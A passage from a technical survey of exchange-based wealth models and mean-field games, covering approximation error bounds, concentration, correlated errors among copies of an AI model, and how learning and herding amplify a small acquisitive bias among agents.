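Economists have good reasons to be suspicious of these models. In ordinary trade both sides expect to gain, but in an exchange model one agent's gain is always another's loss. Most of the models also leave out production, consumption and work. A risk-averse person would turn down a fair bet, so it is unclear why anyone would keep playing the yard-sale game.

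The physicists can answer part of this. Payments in the yard-sale model represent only errors in price. Somebody who pays 100 for a bicycle worth 95 has lost 5, and the model includes only that loss, not the bicycle. People accept the risk of such errors because they want the bicycle. Degond and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their model doesn't track goods and services, and argue that agents exchange money to reach the best level of economic activity.

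Boghosian and colleagues respond to the complaint that the trading rule is arbitrary by arguing that its details hardly matter. As long as each transaction is small, different assumptions about the size of the stakes lead to an equation of the same form for the distribution of wealth, much as very different gases obey the same equations of flow. Bartolucci and Bauermann add that their growth law doesn't require pairwise trades. It could also describe agents on a platform that allocates attention by ranking everyone against a common threshold.

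None of this makes up for the missing production, and Boghosian and colleagues accept that their model would need production and consumption before anyone could use it for policy. The omission probably exaggerates concentration. If agents in the linear model of Bartolucci and Bauermann also earn equal wages and spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, with total wages equal to total spending, the wages have exactly the same effect as redistribution. If that fraction is 2%, a bias of 1% no longer makes their wealth diverge, and any differences in wealth shrink by about 1% a year.

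## When the distribution can stand in for the agents: theorems on accuracy

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it is close to how a finite number of agents would behave. Mathematicians have proved that it often is, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the population size. But their proofs assume that each agent has a negligible effect on the population, which isn't true of an agent that has far more resources than the rest.

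### Why a crowd of interacting agents averages out

If a million people each toss a coin, nearly half of the coins land heads, because the tosses are independent. Agents in a game react to one another, so they aren't independent, but averaging still works because of propagation of chaos. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) explains that "chaos" means the agents' states are independent and follow the same distribution, and that it propagates if a population that starts this way stays this way. With finitely many agents, this is only approximately true. *Derivation of wealth distributions from biased exchange of money* (2021) gives the exact definition for agents who trade money: as the population size $N$ grows, the joint distribution of a fixed number of agents, say two or ten, approaches that of independent agents.

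This happens because each agent makes up only $1/N$ of what any other agent responds to. Medo (2008) worked this out for the exchange model of Bouchaud and Mézard in *Breakdown of the mean-field approximation in a wealth distribution model*. The correlation between two agents' wealth at time $t$ is initially about $t/(N-1)$, so it grows about 100,000 times more slowly among a million agents than among eleven.

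The mean-field approximation can be very accurate. In the Mesa Boltzmann wealth model, agents give money to random partners one unit at a time. With an average of one unit per agent, *Mean-Field Analytical Solution of the Mesa Boltzmann Wealth Model* (2025) puts the fraction of agents with nothing at $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%, and finds that its results agree well with simulations of individual agents.

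*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) separates the error in a game into sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ and an effect of order $1/N$ from the agent's own action. Suppose 100 agents play the fishing game and each visits with probability 0.8. Sampling noise moves attendance by about 0.04 either way, and an agent's own visit adds 0.01. The catch falls linearly with attendance, so the noise cancels out on average and only the agent's own effect remains. A visitor can expect to catch 0.198 instead of 0.2, and an agent that always stayed at home would gain 0.0016. If the catch dropped more steeply above an attendance of 0.8 than below it, the noise would not cancel out, and the error would be of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

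The usual theorem covers both cases. Let the exploitability $\varepsilon_N$ be the most that any one of $N$ agents could gain by abandoning the mean-field policy while everyone else keeps to it. Then

$$\varepsilon_N \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $C$ depends on the game but not on $N$. Garrido-Merchán notes that the bound is vacuous for the 2 to 25 agents in most multi-agent benchmarks and becomes informative at around 1,000. In learning runs with 20, 100 and 1,000 agents, *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) found that larger populations ended up closer to equilibrium, though they mostly took slightly longer to get there.

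The theorem has three main conditions. Rewards and dynamics must respond smoothly to the distribution, so that a small change in it never causes a jump in either. The agents must be exchangeable. Each agent must also be negligible, which *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) defines as meaning that a change in one agent's policy does not alter the path of the population. The proof is short if the population affects rewards but not how agents move between states, since the agents then remain exactly independent, as in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026). Competition for resources rarely fits this case, because each agent's future holdings depend on what the others take now.

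Even when all the conditions hold, the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate applies only to games with finitely many states, or to a single average. When states and actions vary continuously, Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, obtain a bound that shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions (three or more) needed to describe an agent's state and action. With three dimensions, halving the bound takes eight times as many agents instead of four.

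The other limit, which matters more for inequality, is that the theorem bounds how much an agent could gain by deviating, but not how much it holds. In a lottery contest between 1,000 identical agents, one that triples its effort loses only about 0.4% of an average share. If $C$ equals one average share, the theorem allows errors of up to 3% of that share. A population can therefore satisfy the bound while some members win three times as much as others.

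### How the error grows with the time horizon

The constant $C$ can hide a great deal. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how it depends on the length of the game. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two population distributions when everybody keeps to the same policy. For a game of $H$ steps, they prove that

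$$\varepsilon_N \le O\!\left(\frac{H^2\,(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\,\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

or $O(H^3/\sqrt{N})$ if $L = 1$. Suppose the game gets longer, from 50 steps to 100, and we want the same bound as before. We then need about 16 times as many agents if $L$ is well below 1, 64 times as many if $L = 1$, and more than 200,000 times as many if $L = 1.1$.

They also prove that no better proof could remove this exponential growth in general, by constructing a game in which the mean-field solution fails. The game has six states and two actions. Half of the agents start on the left and half on the right. In each two-step round, an agent picks an action and then lands on the left or the right with a probability that depends steeply on how the population was divided. An imbalance grows about fivefold per round.

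In an infinite population, the division is exactly even and stays that way, and the only equilibrium is to pick actions at random. In a finite population, chance produces an imbalance of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which the game magnifies until everybody is on the same side. With a million agents this takes four or five rounds, and making the population a thousand times larger adds only about two more. Yardim and colleagues chose the rewards so that, once everyone is on one side, picking at random loses reward in proportion to the remaining length of the game. Agents that follow the mean-field policy cannot avoid this loss unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$. The same proof suggests that another simple policy, which never changes over time, would do well in the finite population on average over a long game.

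For infinite-horizon games with discount factor $\gamma$, they obtain an error of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{N}$, provided that the dynamics never increase the distance between distributions. Without this condition, the error in their worst case shrinks only as $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. Halving the error then takes about 12,000 times as many agents at $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 130,000 times as many at $\gamma = 0.96$. Making agents slightly more patient, by raising $\gamma$, is one way to model an acquisitive bias, so in these games a bias can make the mean-field model less accurate as well as change its prediction.

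Finding the equilibrium can also be computationally hard, even when the rules of the game are known exactly. Yardim and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method solves all of them. The class includes finding an equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. In the stationary case, even finding a stable distribution for a fixed policy is PPAD-complete. With a finite horizon, finding the equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two steps, even if the population influences only rewards. Efficient methods exist when agents prefer to avoid crowds, as in the fishing game, or when the dynamics bring distributions closer together. A game in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead need not satisfy either condition.

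### Extensions since 2024

Later theorems mostly show that the error stays small in more kinds of games. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) covers games in which agents act in batches instead of all at once. The bound of $C/\sqrt{N}$ still holds unless the movements of the active agents depend too strongly on the distribution. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) treats agents whose model of the game is wrong. Errors may accumulate over time there, and the guarantee requires their discounted sum to remain finite.

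*Uniform in time propagation of chaos for noisy mean-field coupled maps* (2026) proves that the error can stay at order $1/\sqrt{N}$ forever. It studies points that move around a circle under each other's influence and random noise, where any initial dependence between the points shrinks by a constant factor at every step. These points make no choices, but their contrast with the six-state game shows that how long the mean-field description stays accurate depends on whether the dynamics shrink or magnify small differences. Compounding gains magnify them, so the description stays accurate only for a limited time.

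Other work relaxes the assumption that agents are identical. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far any agent's dynamics and rewards can differ from the population's average rules, by $\alpha$ and $\beta$ respectively, and obtain an error of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \alpha + \beta .$$

A larger population reduces only the first term. If a bias in some agents makes $\beta = 0.01$, adding agents beyond about 10,000 hardly reduces the error. So a modeller who treats slightly biased and unbiased agents as identical has an error about as large as the bias under study.

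Sorting agents into types avoids this but leaves fewer agents in each group. When agents respond only to the whole population's distribution, Cont and Hu bound the sampling error for $K$ groups by a multiple of $(K/N)^{1/d}$. For a million agents and three dimensions, this factor is 0.01 with one group and 0.1 with a thousand. Their theorem also covers only the average gain from deviating across agents, which is a serious weakness when the question is whether a few agents will pull ahead of the rest. If one agent in a thousand could gain 10 units and the others nothing, the average gain would be only 0.01 units.

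### When a prediction of concentration removes its own premise

Head counts are misleading once holdings are unequal, because prices and contests respond to resources. Suppose an aggregate is the sum of the agents' actions, weighted by their resource shares $s_i$, and each action contains an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the aggregate error is then

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}},$$

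where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of agents. It takes the place of $N$ in the averaging argument. If one agent holds 30% of all resources, the sum of squared shares is at least 0.09, so the effective number is at most about 11, however many agents exist. The aggregate error is at least $0.3\sigma$, compared with $0.001\sigma$ for a million equal agents. More generally, an agent with a share $s$ contributes an error of $s\sigma$ on its own, so a model that needs an accuracy of 1% of $\sigma$ is in trouble as soon as any agent holds more than 1%.

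A mean-field model that predicts strong concentration therefore predicts a population to which it doesn't apply. The assumptions of the formal theorems fail for such a population too. Cont and Hu, for example, require states to stay within fixed bounds, but an agent that keeps 30% of the total as the population grows holds 300 times the average among 1,000 agents and 300,000 times the average among a million.

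Some of the model's predictions survive this. Whether small leads grow or shrink depends on how agents behave while they are all still small, so the mean-field answer about the direction is sound. So is most of the early phase. If leads compound at a rate $b$, a sampling error of $1/\sqrt{N}$ needs about $\ln N/(2b)$ to become large, which for a million agents and a rate of 1% a year is roughly 690 years. (This supposes that leads stay proportional. In the biased-exchange model with an exponent above 1, the breakdown comes after a finite time.)

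Predictions about groups are also more accurate than predictions about individuals. When 10,000 patient savers in a population of a million own half of all wealth, the effective number of agents is still about 40,000 and the aggregate error is only $0.005\sigma$. The mean-field model can describe the biased group's gains on the others from beginning to end, but it can't describe a single agent's rise all the way to dominance.

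The end state is unreliable partly because a large agent has reasons to behave differently. Suppose one owner controls 30% of the agents in the fishing game and wants to maximize their combined payoff. All the small agents go fishing. The owner sends only a sixth of its agents and leaves the rest in their gardens, because sending them all would spoil its own catch. Attendance is then 0.75, so the small agents earn 0.25 each, while the owner's earn about 0.21 on average. The mean-field game predicts 0.2 for everyone. Here a large agent reduces waste, and the small ones benefit more than the owner does. In a contest, it could instead use its size to shut them out, as the low-cost miner did to some extent, and a model without large agents can't distinguish between these outcomes.

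#### A time limit even without a dominant agent

The mean-field distribution can also expire while every agent is still fairly small. In the model of Bouchaud and Mézard, luck with investments multiplies wealth and spending spreads it out again. The average wealth of an infinite population stays constant. In a finite one it wanders, because the luck of the richest agents doesn't average out completely. Medo estimates that the mean-field distribution lasts for about

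$$\frac{(1-\sigma^2)\,N}{2\sigma^2}$$

units of time, where one unit is the time agents take to spend all their wealth once, and $\sigma^2$, which must be below 1, now measures the strength of luck per unit. The factor $(1-\sigma^2)N$ is the effective number of agents under the mean-field distribution. Afterwards, the agents' fortunes rise and fall together, and average wealth is usually far below its expected value, which Medo compares to frequent economic depressions. A simulated population of ten agents skipped the mean-field stage altogether.

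This time limit hardly matters for a large, well-mixed population. With investment luck of 10% a year and spending of 2% a year, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 and a unit of time is 50 years, so the limit for a million agents would be about 25 million years. But on a network, the limit depends on the average number of trading partners instead of the population size. With four partners each, it would be on the order of two centuries. Bouchaud and Mézard reported stable power-law tails in such a network, but Medo suspects that their simulations were too short or too small to show the breakdown. A tax that pulls everyone's wealth towards a fixed level removes the time limit.

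Theories that go beyond the mean field also have trouble with condensation. For agents with $k$ partners each, Ichinomiya puts the threshold for condensation, in his looser sense, at an exchange of $\sigma^2/(k-1)$ with each partner, where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of luck per year. With four partners, this is a third higher than in mean-field theory. But his theory applies only to populations that haven't condensed.

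### Copies that make the same mistakes

Exchangeable agents need not be independent. A thousand copies of one AI model are as exchangeable as agents can be, yet they may all misread a situation in the same way. Split each agent's error into a part that all the copies share, with variance $c\sigma^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-c)\sigma^2$. Any two errors then have correlation $c$, and the variance of the average error is

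$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{N}\right).$$

The second term vanishes as the population grows, but the first one stays.

| Correlation $c$ | Standard deviation, 1,000 agents | Standard deviation, 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.032\sigma$ | $0.001\sigma$ |
| 0.001 | $0.045\sigma$ | $0.032\sigma$ |
| 0.01 | $0.105\sigma$ | $0.100\sigma$ |
| 0.1 | $0.318\sigma$ | $0.316\sigma$ |

If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, a million copies average them out no better than ten independent agents would. If the copies also hold unequal resources, $N_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $N$, so correlation and inequality both increase the same error.

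This changes what agents should do. In the fishing game, suppose that a million agents each visit with probability 0.8, but that their visits have a correlation of 0.1. Attendance then has a standard deviation of about 0.13. An agent tends to go on the days when the others go too, so it catches 0.18 per visit on average instead of 0.2. The average payoff drops from 0.2 to 0.184, and an agent would gain 0.016 by always staying at home. This gain stays the same however large the population is, whereas in the usual theorem it would disappear as the population grows.

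Shared errors affect all copies alike, so they don't by themselves make one copy richer than another. They move resources between the copies as a group and everybody else, in jumps that a smooth mean-field path doesn't contain.

### Repairing the model

Mean-field games with common noise model errors that agents share. The population's path depends on the history of the shared shocks. Given that history, the agents are again nearly independent, a property that *Conditional propagation of chaos for systems of particles with polynomial interactions* (2026) uses in its proofs. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) gives the corresponding accuracy. When agents are independent given the shocks, a population average typically differs from its conditional mean by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and that conditional mean still depends on the shocks.

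Accounting for shared shocks takes more computation. Step 1 of the mean-field loop is to guess a single path for the distribution, but if a shared shock can go one of two ways in each of 20 time steps, there are about a million paths to plan for. The policy can instead depend on the current distribution. With ten possible levels of holdings, and the fraction of agents at each level rounded to the nearest percent, there are about four trillion distributions.

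Makkar and colleagues reduce this burden by learning a short summary of the population. In their routing example, the traffic on 56 road segments replaces a distribution over 400 combinations of trip and route. They also show that the current summary may not be enough to value an action, because populations with the same summary can develop differently. The choice of summary needs care when studying concentration, because average holdings can be the same whether or not one agent owns 30% of the total.

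Games with a major player can model an agent that has become large. The small agents respond both to their own distribution and to the major player, which takes into account how its actions move them, as the owner did in the fishing example. The major player's luck and mistakes don't average out, so they affect everyone else like common noise and require the same extra computation. The modeller also has to decide beforehand which agent is the major one. The model can therefore be used to work out what a dominant agent would do, but not to predict which of a million similar agents will become dominant, or whether any will. An agent may also be large in influence rather than holdings, as a few coordinators were in one incident with deployed agents. Carmona and Laurière describe reinforcement-learning models that go beyond identical agents, including those with major players, as rare.

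Graphon games drop the assumption that every agent interacts with every other agent. A graphon is a function that gives the strength of the connection between any two positions in an infinitely large network. Each agent has a position and responds to the distribution of its own neighbours. *Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean-Field Games in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (2026) obtains an approximate equilibrium for finite networks, provided the networks converge to a known graphon as they grow. The modeller therefore has to know the network and compute a distribution for each position in it.

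Neighbourhoods also have to be large enough for averaging to work within them. In *Graphexon Mean Field Games on Large Network Limits* (2026), which puts a cluster of agents at every node, even the smallest cluster must grow without limit. *Mean Field Games* (2026) extends the theory to large sparse networks and proves that the error vanishes but doesn't show how fast. An agent with four trading partners remains outside the usual graphon theory, although Medo's time limit is shortest for such agents. Yardim and He point out that graphon games still rest on an exact symmetry and reduce to ordinary mean-field games. Adding an agent's position to its state records who trades with whom, but it doesn't make any agent large.

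## How weak learners turn a small bias into a large one, or fail to

We can identify an equilibrium without knowing how a population would reach it. Software agents usually start with poor policies and improve them by trial and error, all at the same time. If agents tend to copy what most others do, learning can turn a slight bias into a large one. If they tend to avoid it, most of the bias disappears. Both effects are small if the agents' choices are noisy enough.

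### Learning rules for a whole population

The plain mean-field loop, which mathematicians call fixed-point iteration, sends everybody to the fishing ground one day and nobody the next. Fictitious play avoids this by responding to the average of all past rounds instead of the latest one. Round $k$ has three steps:

1. Find the best policy against the average distribution so far.
2. Work out the distribution that results if everybody follows this policy.
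3. Mix this distribution into the average with weight $1/k$.

If the first guess is an empty fishing ground, average attendance goes from 1 to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5, which is the equilibrium. It stays close after that, because round $k$ can move the average by no more than about $1/k$. But the best response in each round is still for everyone to go or for no one to go. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) points out that convergence applies to the average, not to the latest best response, so agents that always played the latest best response might never play the equilibrium.

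Online mirror descent keeps a running score for every action. In each round it calculates the reward each action would bring against the current crowd, adds this to the action's score, and applies a softmax rule to the scores to get the next policy. At the fishing ground, with a step size of 1 and an even split at the start, attendance goes from 0.50 to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.67, and then rises slowly to 0.8. Because the scores accumulate, even a small advantage eventually determines the choice almost completely if it persists. A softmax rule applied only to the latest rewards would keep choosing partly at random, however long the advantage lasted.

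Guo and Laurière compared these rules on a simulated crowd in a concert room, where people want to be near two spots but dislike crowding. After 1,000 rounds without random movement, mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had reduced what an agent could gain by deviating to 0.008, while fixed-point iteration was still oscillating. Agents have to learn more slowly when they react more strongly to each other. When the crowding penalty was made ten times as large, mirror descent failed with the same step size, and a step size of 0.01 reduced the possible gain to 0.66.

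Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) describe an older method in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions given the mean action of its neighbours, which replaces dozens of separate interactions with one. The agents choose by softmax, observe the new mean action, update their estimates and repeat. The convergence proof relies on the strong assumption that every game the agents meet during training has an equilibrium that is either best for everybody or a saddle point, where an agent loses if it deviates but not if the others do. They report that the method also works in practice when this assumption fails. In their example, nine agents on a grid each choose up or down and earn more when they match more of their neighbours. All up and all down are equally good, so early luck decides between them.

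Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be, although finding an equilibrium remains hard in the worst case. In a routing game with 50 drivers, Guo and Laurière needed about 120 seconds for 20 updates of a standard method for finite games and 0.076 seconds for 20 updates of mirror descent on the mean-field version. (They did not check whether the two had become equally accurate.)

Data are a bigger problem. Makkar and colleagues learn a game from logged behaviour, but the logs only show how rewards respond to populations that occurred, and a newly learned policy creates a different population. Their guarantee therefore requires logs that cover the new policy and the plausible deviations from it. In their routing test, the learned summary of the population outperformed models that ignored this structure, and with plenty of data it came close to a model given the true distribution.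 Such a model, trained on logs from a fairly equal population, would still provide little basis for predicting what happens once holdings are concentrated.

### Crowding, herding and where learning ends up

The most common convergence proofs assume that the game is monotone, which roughly means that options become less attractive as more agents choose them. Let $\nu(x,a)$ be the fraction of the population that is in state $x$ and takes action $a$. The condition, named after Lasry and Lions, is that any two different distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$ satisfy

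$$\sum_{x,a}\big[r(x,a,\nu)-r(x,a,\nu')\big]\,\big[\nu(x,a)-\nu'(x,a)\big]<0 .$$

At the fishing ground, the sum is $-(m-m')^2$ for two levels of attendance $m$ and $m'$, so the condition holds. Guo and Laurière prove that all equilibria of a monotone game have the same distribution, so the starting point can't matter in the long run. Laurière and colleagues report proofs that fictitious play and mirror descent reach this equilibrium, at least in idealized versions that learn in continuous time.

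Even when learning has a single destination, a small bias can have a large effect. In the lottery contest with linear costs, effort also becomes less worthwhile as the others spend more, yet a bias of 0.1% tripled an agent's share. The definition also requires that the population not affect how agents move between states, which excludes many games about resources. In Becker's saving model, more saving by others lowers the interest rate, which is a form of crowding. But the interest rate also determines how fast each household's wealth grows, so the theorem doesn't apply.

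Learning can converge even in some games that are not monotone. In a potential game, one function describes everybody's incentives, so agents that each improve their own position also increase that function. *Primal--Dual Kullback--Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) lists several proofs that fictitious play converges in such games, and *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) extends convergence to games with common noise that need not be monotone. But the function may have several local maxima, and then the population's history determines which one it approaches.

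Guo and Laurière give the example of animals that are safest wherever the rest of their group is. Three of the five places are equally good, so there are at least three equilibria. They ran a numerical solver 20 times from starting points near each of these equilibria, and it ended up closest to the intended one in 65% to 75% of the runs. From starting points much further away, it did so in 25% to 45% of the runs, which is not far from picking one of the three at random. The solver is optimization software, not a model of how animals learn, but its results show that predicting a single equilibrium is of little use in such a game.

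Learning may also never settle. When there are several equilibria, Laurière and colleagues report a weaker guarantee for a version of fictitious play. If a mediator drew one of the past policies at random and recommended it to everyone, then in the long run no agent could gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. The population can keep cycling even when this guarantee holds.

These rules for computing an equilibrium all produce one policy shared by every agent, so they cannot show one agent gaining an advantage by learning faster. They can only show how far the whole population shifts.

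### The average leaning of a noisy population

Suppose each agent repeatedly chooses between taking more of a resource and leaving it alone. Let $m$ be the fraction that takes minus the fraction that leaves, so $m$ is 1 if everyone takes, 0 if the population is evenly split and −1 if no one takes. An agent gains $\Delta + \beta m$ more by taking than by leaving. Here $\Delta$ is the acquisitive bias, and $\beta$ measures how much more attractive taking becomes when others do it too.

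A softmax chooser with noise $\tau$ takes with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+\beta m)/\tau}} ,$$

so its own average leaning, $2P-1$, is $\tanh\!\big((\Delta+\beta m)/2\tau\big)$. If everybody chooses like this, the average leaning of the agents must equal the $m$ they respond to. Writing $b = \Delta/2\tau$ for the bias and $J = \beta/2\tau$ for the pull of the others, both relative to the noise, gives

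$$m = \tanh(b + J m).$$

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, made this equation a standard tool in economics and showed that several equilibria appear once the pull exceeds a threshold. With no bias, the threshold is $J=1$. The equation can also describe varied tastes rather than weak optimization. In *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014), agents' payoffs contain a random part that follows a logistic distribution, so varied tastes would look just like mistakes. The exact form of the noise doesn't matter much, since *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* notes that other distributions also produce several equilibria.

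With $b = 0.05$, an agent that ignored all the others would take 52.5% of the time. The population's behaviour depends on $J$:

| Pull of the others, $J$ | Average leaning, $m$ | Agents that take |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| −1 | 0.025 | 51% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 0.73 or −0.50 | 86% or 25% |

For small leanings the solution is about $b/(1-J)$. Each agent's bias shifts the others by $J$ times as much, which in turn shifts everyone by $J^2$ times as much, and so on. At $J=0.9$, a tiny bias and the shifts it causes add up to 10 times the original bias. For a bias of 0.05 the factor is only 7, because agents that already take most of the time have little room to take more.

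Amplification is strongest near $J=1$, where $m$ is about $\sqrt[3]{3b}$. A bias of 0.05 then produces a leaning of 0.50, and a bias a thousand times smaller still produces a leaning of 0.05.

#### More noise, less amplification

Noise appears in both $b$ and $J$, so it weakens both the bias and the copying that would amplify it. With $b=0.05$ and $J=0.9$, 67% of agents take. If their choices become twice as noisy, this falls to 52%. If their choices become half as noisy, it rises to 97%, provided the population starts evenly split. A fourfold improvement in how reliably agents pick the better option thus raises the share who take from 52% to 97%, with no change in what they want. So evidence that a slight bias is harmless in one generation of agents may not carry over to a more capable one.

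Noise also reduces the losses from crowding and bias. At the fishing ground, where $J$ is negative, weak optimizers with $\tau = 1$ settle at an attendance of 0.56 instead of 0.8. Their average payoff is 0.33, compared with 0.2 for perfect optimizers and a maximum of 0.36 under a planner. If every agent perceives an extra payoff of 0.1 per visit, the weak optimizers' attendance rises only to 0.58 and their average payoff hardly changes, while the same bias cuts the perfect optimizers' payoff by almost half.

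A strongly negative $J$ can still make the population swing back and forth if everybody responds at once. At $J=-4$, a population that leans towards taking makes leaving so attractive that nearly everybody leaves in the next round, and then nearly everybody takes. Guo and Laurière show that moving only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new response stops these swings if $\alpha$ is below $2/(1+|J|)$, which is 0.4 here. With herding and $J$ above 1, they show that moving more slowly cannot keep an unbiased population at the even split.

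#### Two stable states

At $J=1.2$ the outcome depends on where the population starts. A population that starts evenly split rises to 0.73, but one that starts below about −0.30 settles near −0.50, where only a quarter of the agents take even though all of them are biased towards taking. This lower state disappears once $b$ exceeds 0.056, so increasing $b$ from 0.05 to 0.06 would move the population from −0.50 to 0.74.

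Chance can do the same in a small population. If agents reconsider one at a time, the typical time for random fluctuations to move the population out of the lower state grows roughly like $e^{0.0009N}$, so a thousand agents would leave it quickly but a million would practically never leave. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the better bet for an agent with no idea what the others will do, even if another equilibrium would give everyone a higher payoff. Here, taking is risk-dominant whenever the bias is positive.

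When agents start evenly split, the bias is more likely to determine the outcome in a larger population. With $J=1.2$ and a bias of 0.001, a thousand agents end up in the high-taking state about 53% of the time, since luck mostly determines the direction. A million agents end up there about 98% of the time, because their individual luck averages out while the shared bias remains.

### What herding does for the biased group

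So far every agent has had the bias. If only a tenth of them have it, again with $b=0.05$, and everybody feels the same pull, the two groups behave as follows. (For $J=1.2$ the table shows the upper state.)

| Pull of the others, $J$ | Biased agents that take | Unbiased agents that take |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| 0 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| 1.2 | 84.6% | 83.2% |

Herding makes both groups take more, but it doesn't increase the difference between them, which never exceeds 2.5 percentage points. At $J=1.2$ the difference shrinks, because nearly all the agents take anyway. Crowding cancels most of the bias's effect on the average but leaves the difference intact, because the unbiased agents take slightly less in response.

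So this mechanism on its own makes no agent rich and gives the biased group no growing lead. It changes how the whole population behaves, and the likely cost is waste, as in contests where all the agents spend more on a prize of the same size. Individual fortunes diverge only if holdings compound as well, and then the 2.5 points matter for the same reason that a slight edge in exchange does. Anybody who looked only for a gap between biased and unbiased agents would miss the effect of herding completely. (With language-model agents, experimenters can measure the pull directly, by varying what an agent is told about the others' choices.)

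### Agents that learn from their own rewards

The softmax rule can describe learners as well as people who make mistakes. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) credits the economist Alan Kirman and coworkers with showing that the rule can result from a compromise between trying out options and using the best one found so far. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of how much each action is worth. For a simple repeated choice, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new reward.

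Let $D$ be the difference between an average agent's estimates for taking and leaving. If agents can observe what both options would have paid, $D$ changes in each round by

$$\alpha\,(\Delta + \beta m - D), \qquad \text{with } m = \tanh(D/2\tau).$$

$D$ stops changing when $D = \Delta + \beta m$, which is Brock and Durlauf's equation again. Slow Q-learners therefore end up in the same states as a population of fixed softmax choosers. The learning rate determines how long this takes, and a low rate also slows responses in a crowded game.

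Because of this delay, a test that stops too early can make it look as if the agents barely influence each other. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $b = 0.05$, $J = 1.2$ and no initial preference, the average leaning is about 0.055 after 100 rounds, hardly more than the individual bias, but it reaches 0.5 after about 650 rounds and then approaches 0.73.

Most Q-learners see only the reward for the action they chose, so their estimates also depend on luck. An agent that got low rewards from taking will rarely try it again and may not find out that its estimate was too low. Hu, Leung and Leung (2019) developed a mean-field theory of Q-learning populations that tracks the whole distribution of Q-values instead of only the average. The distribution matters for inequality because identical agents with different early luck can behave differently for a long time.

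### Forecasting from prices instead of distributions

An agent in the herding model needs to know only one number, the average leaning. Savers in an economy with common shocks seem to need far more information. They care about future interest rates, which depend on how much everybody will save, and that depends on who holds the wealth. In the standard theory, a household therefore has to forecast the entire distribution of wealth to forecast a single price.

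Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that nobody forecasts the whole distribution of assets. Somebody thinking about a mortgage would have to predict the asset holdings of the whole country, or perhaps the whole world. The resulting equation, known as the master equation and nicknamed the "Monster equation", is hard to solve even with economists' best numerical methods. Moll also rejects the common shortcut in which households forecast a few statistics of the distribution, such as its mean, because real people don't do that either. He wants models in which people forecast prices directly and still make the best decisions they can given those forecasts.

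Moll co-authored one answer to his challenge, *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes that a household understands its own budget and income risk but has to learn about prices from experience. Its policy depends on its own situation and on current prices. The method simulates the whole economy with every household following this policy, estimates the average lifetime utility that results, adjusts the policy to increase it, and repeats. The simulation still contains the full distribution of wealth, but households don't use it to make decisions.

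This method solves the Krusell-Smith model in about 55 seconds, and the economy moves almost exactly as it does when households forecast the distribution. Letting households also look at past prices makes no meaningful difference, which suggests that current prices already contain most of the information a saver needs. Yang, Wang and colleagues present the method as an efficient way to compute equilibria, not as a realistic account of how people learn.

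Moll's objection barely weakens the predictions about slightly more patient savers. With log utility and no wages, these savers need no forecast, and in Becker's steady state each household only compares the current return with its own impatience. Differences in how well agents learn could matter more, because an agent that interprets prices better earns a higher return, and that advantage compounds just as extra patience does.

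The objection is more serious for predictions about booms and crises, which may redistribute a great deal of wealth. Moll suggests that unjustified optimism and pessimism may drive such episodes. If people expect prices to keep rising because they have been rising, each purchase makes buying look better to everybody else. This makes $J$ positive, so a slight eagerness to buy could grow into a large one.

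*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that learning from prices trains households to treat prices as given, by blocking the part of the calculation that would show how their own choices affect prices. This is harmless while every household is small, but an agent trained this way can never discover that a dominant owner gains by holding back investment.

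## Simulations of reinforcement-learning populations that share resources

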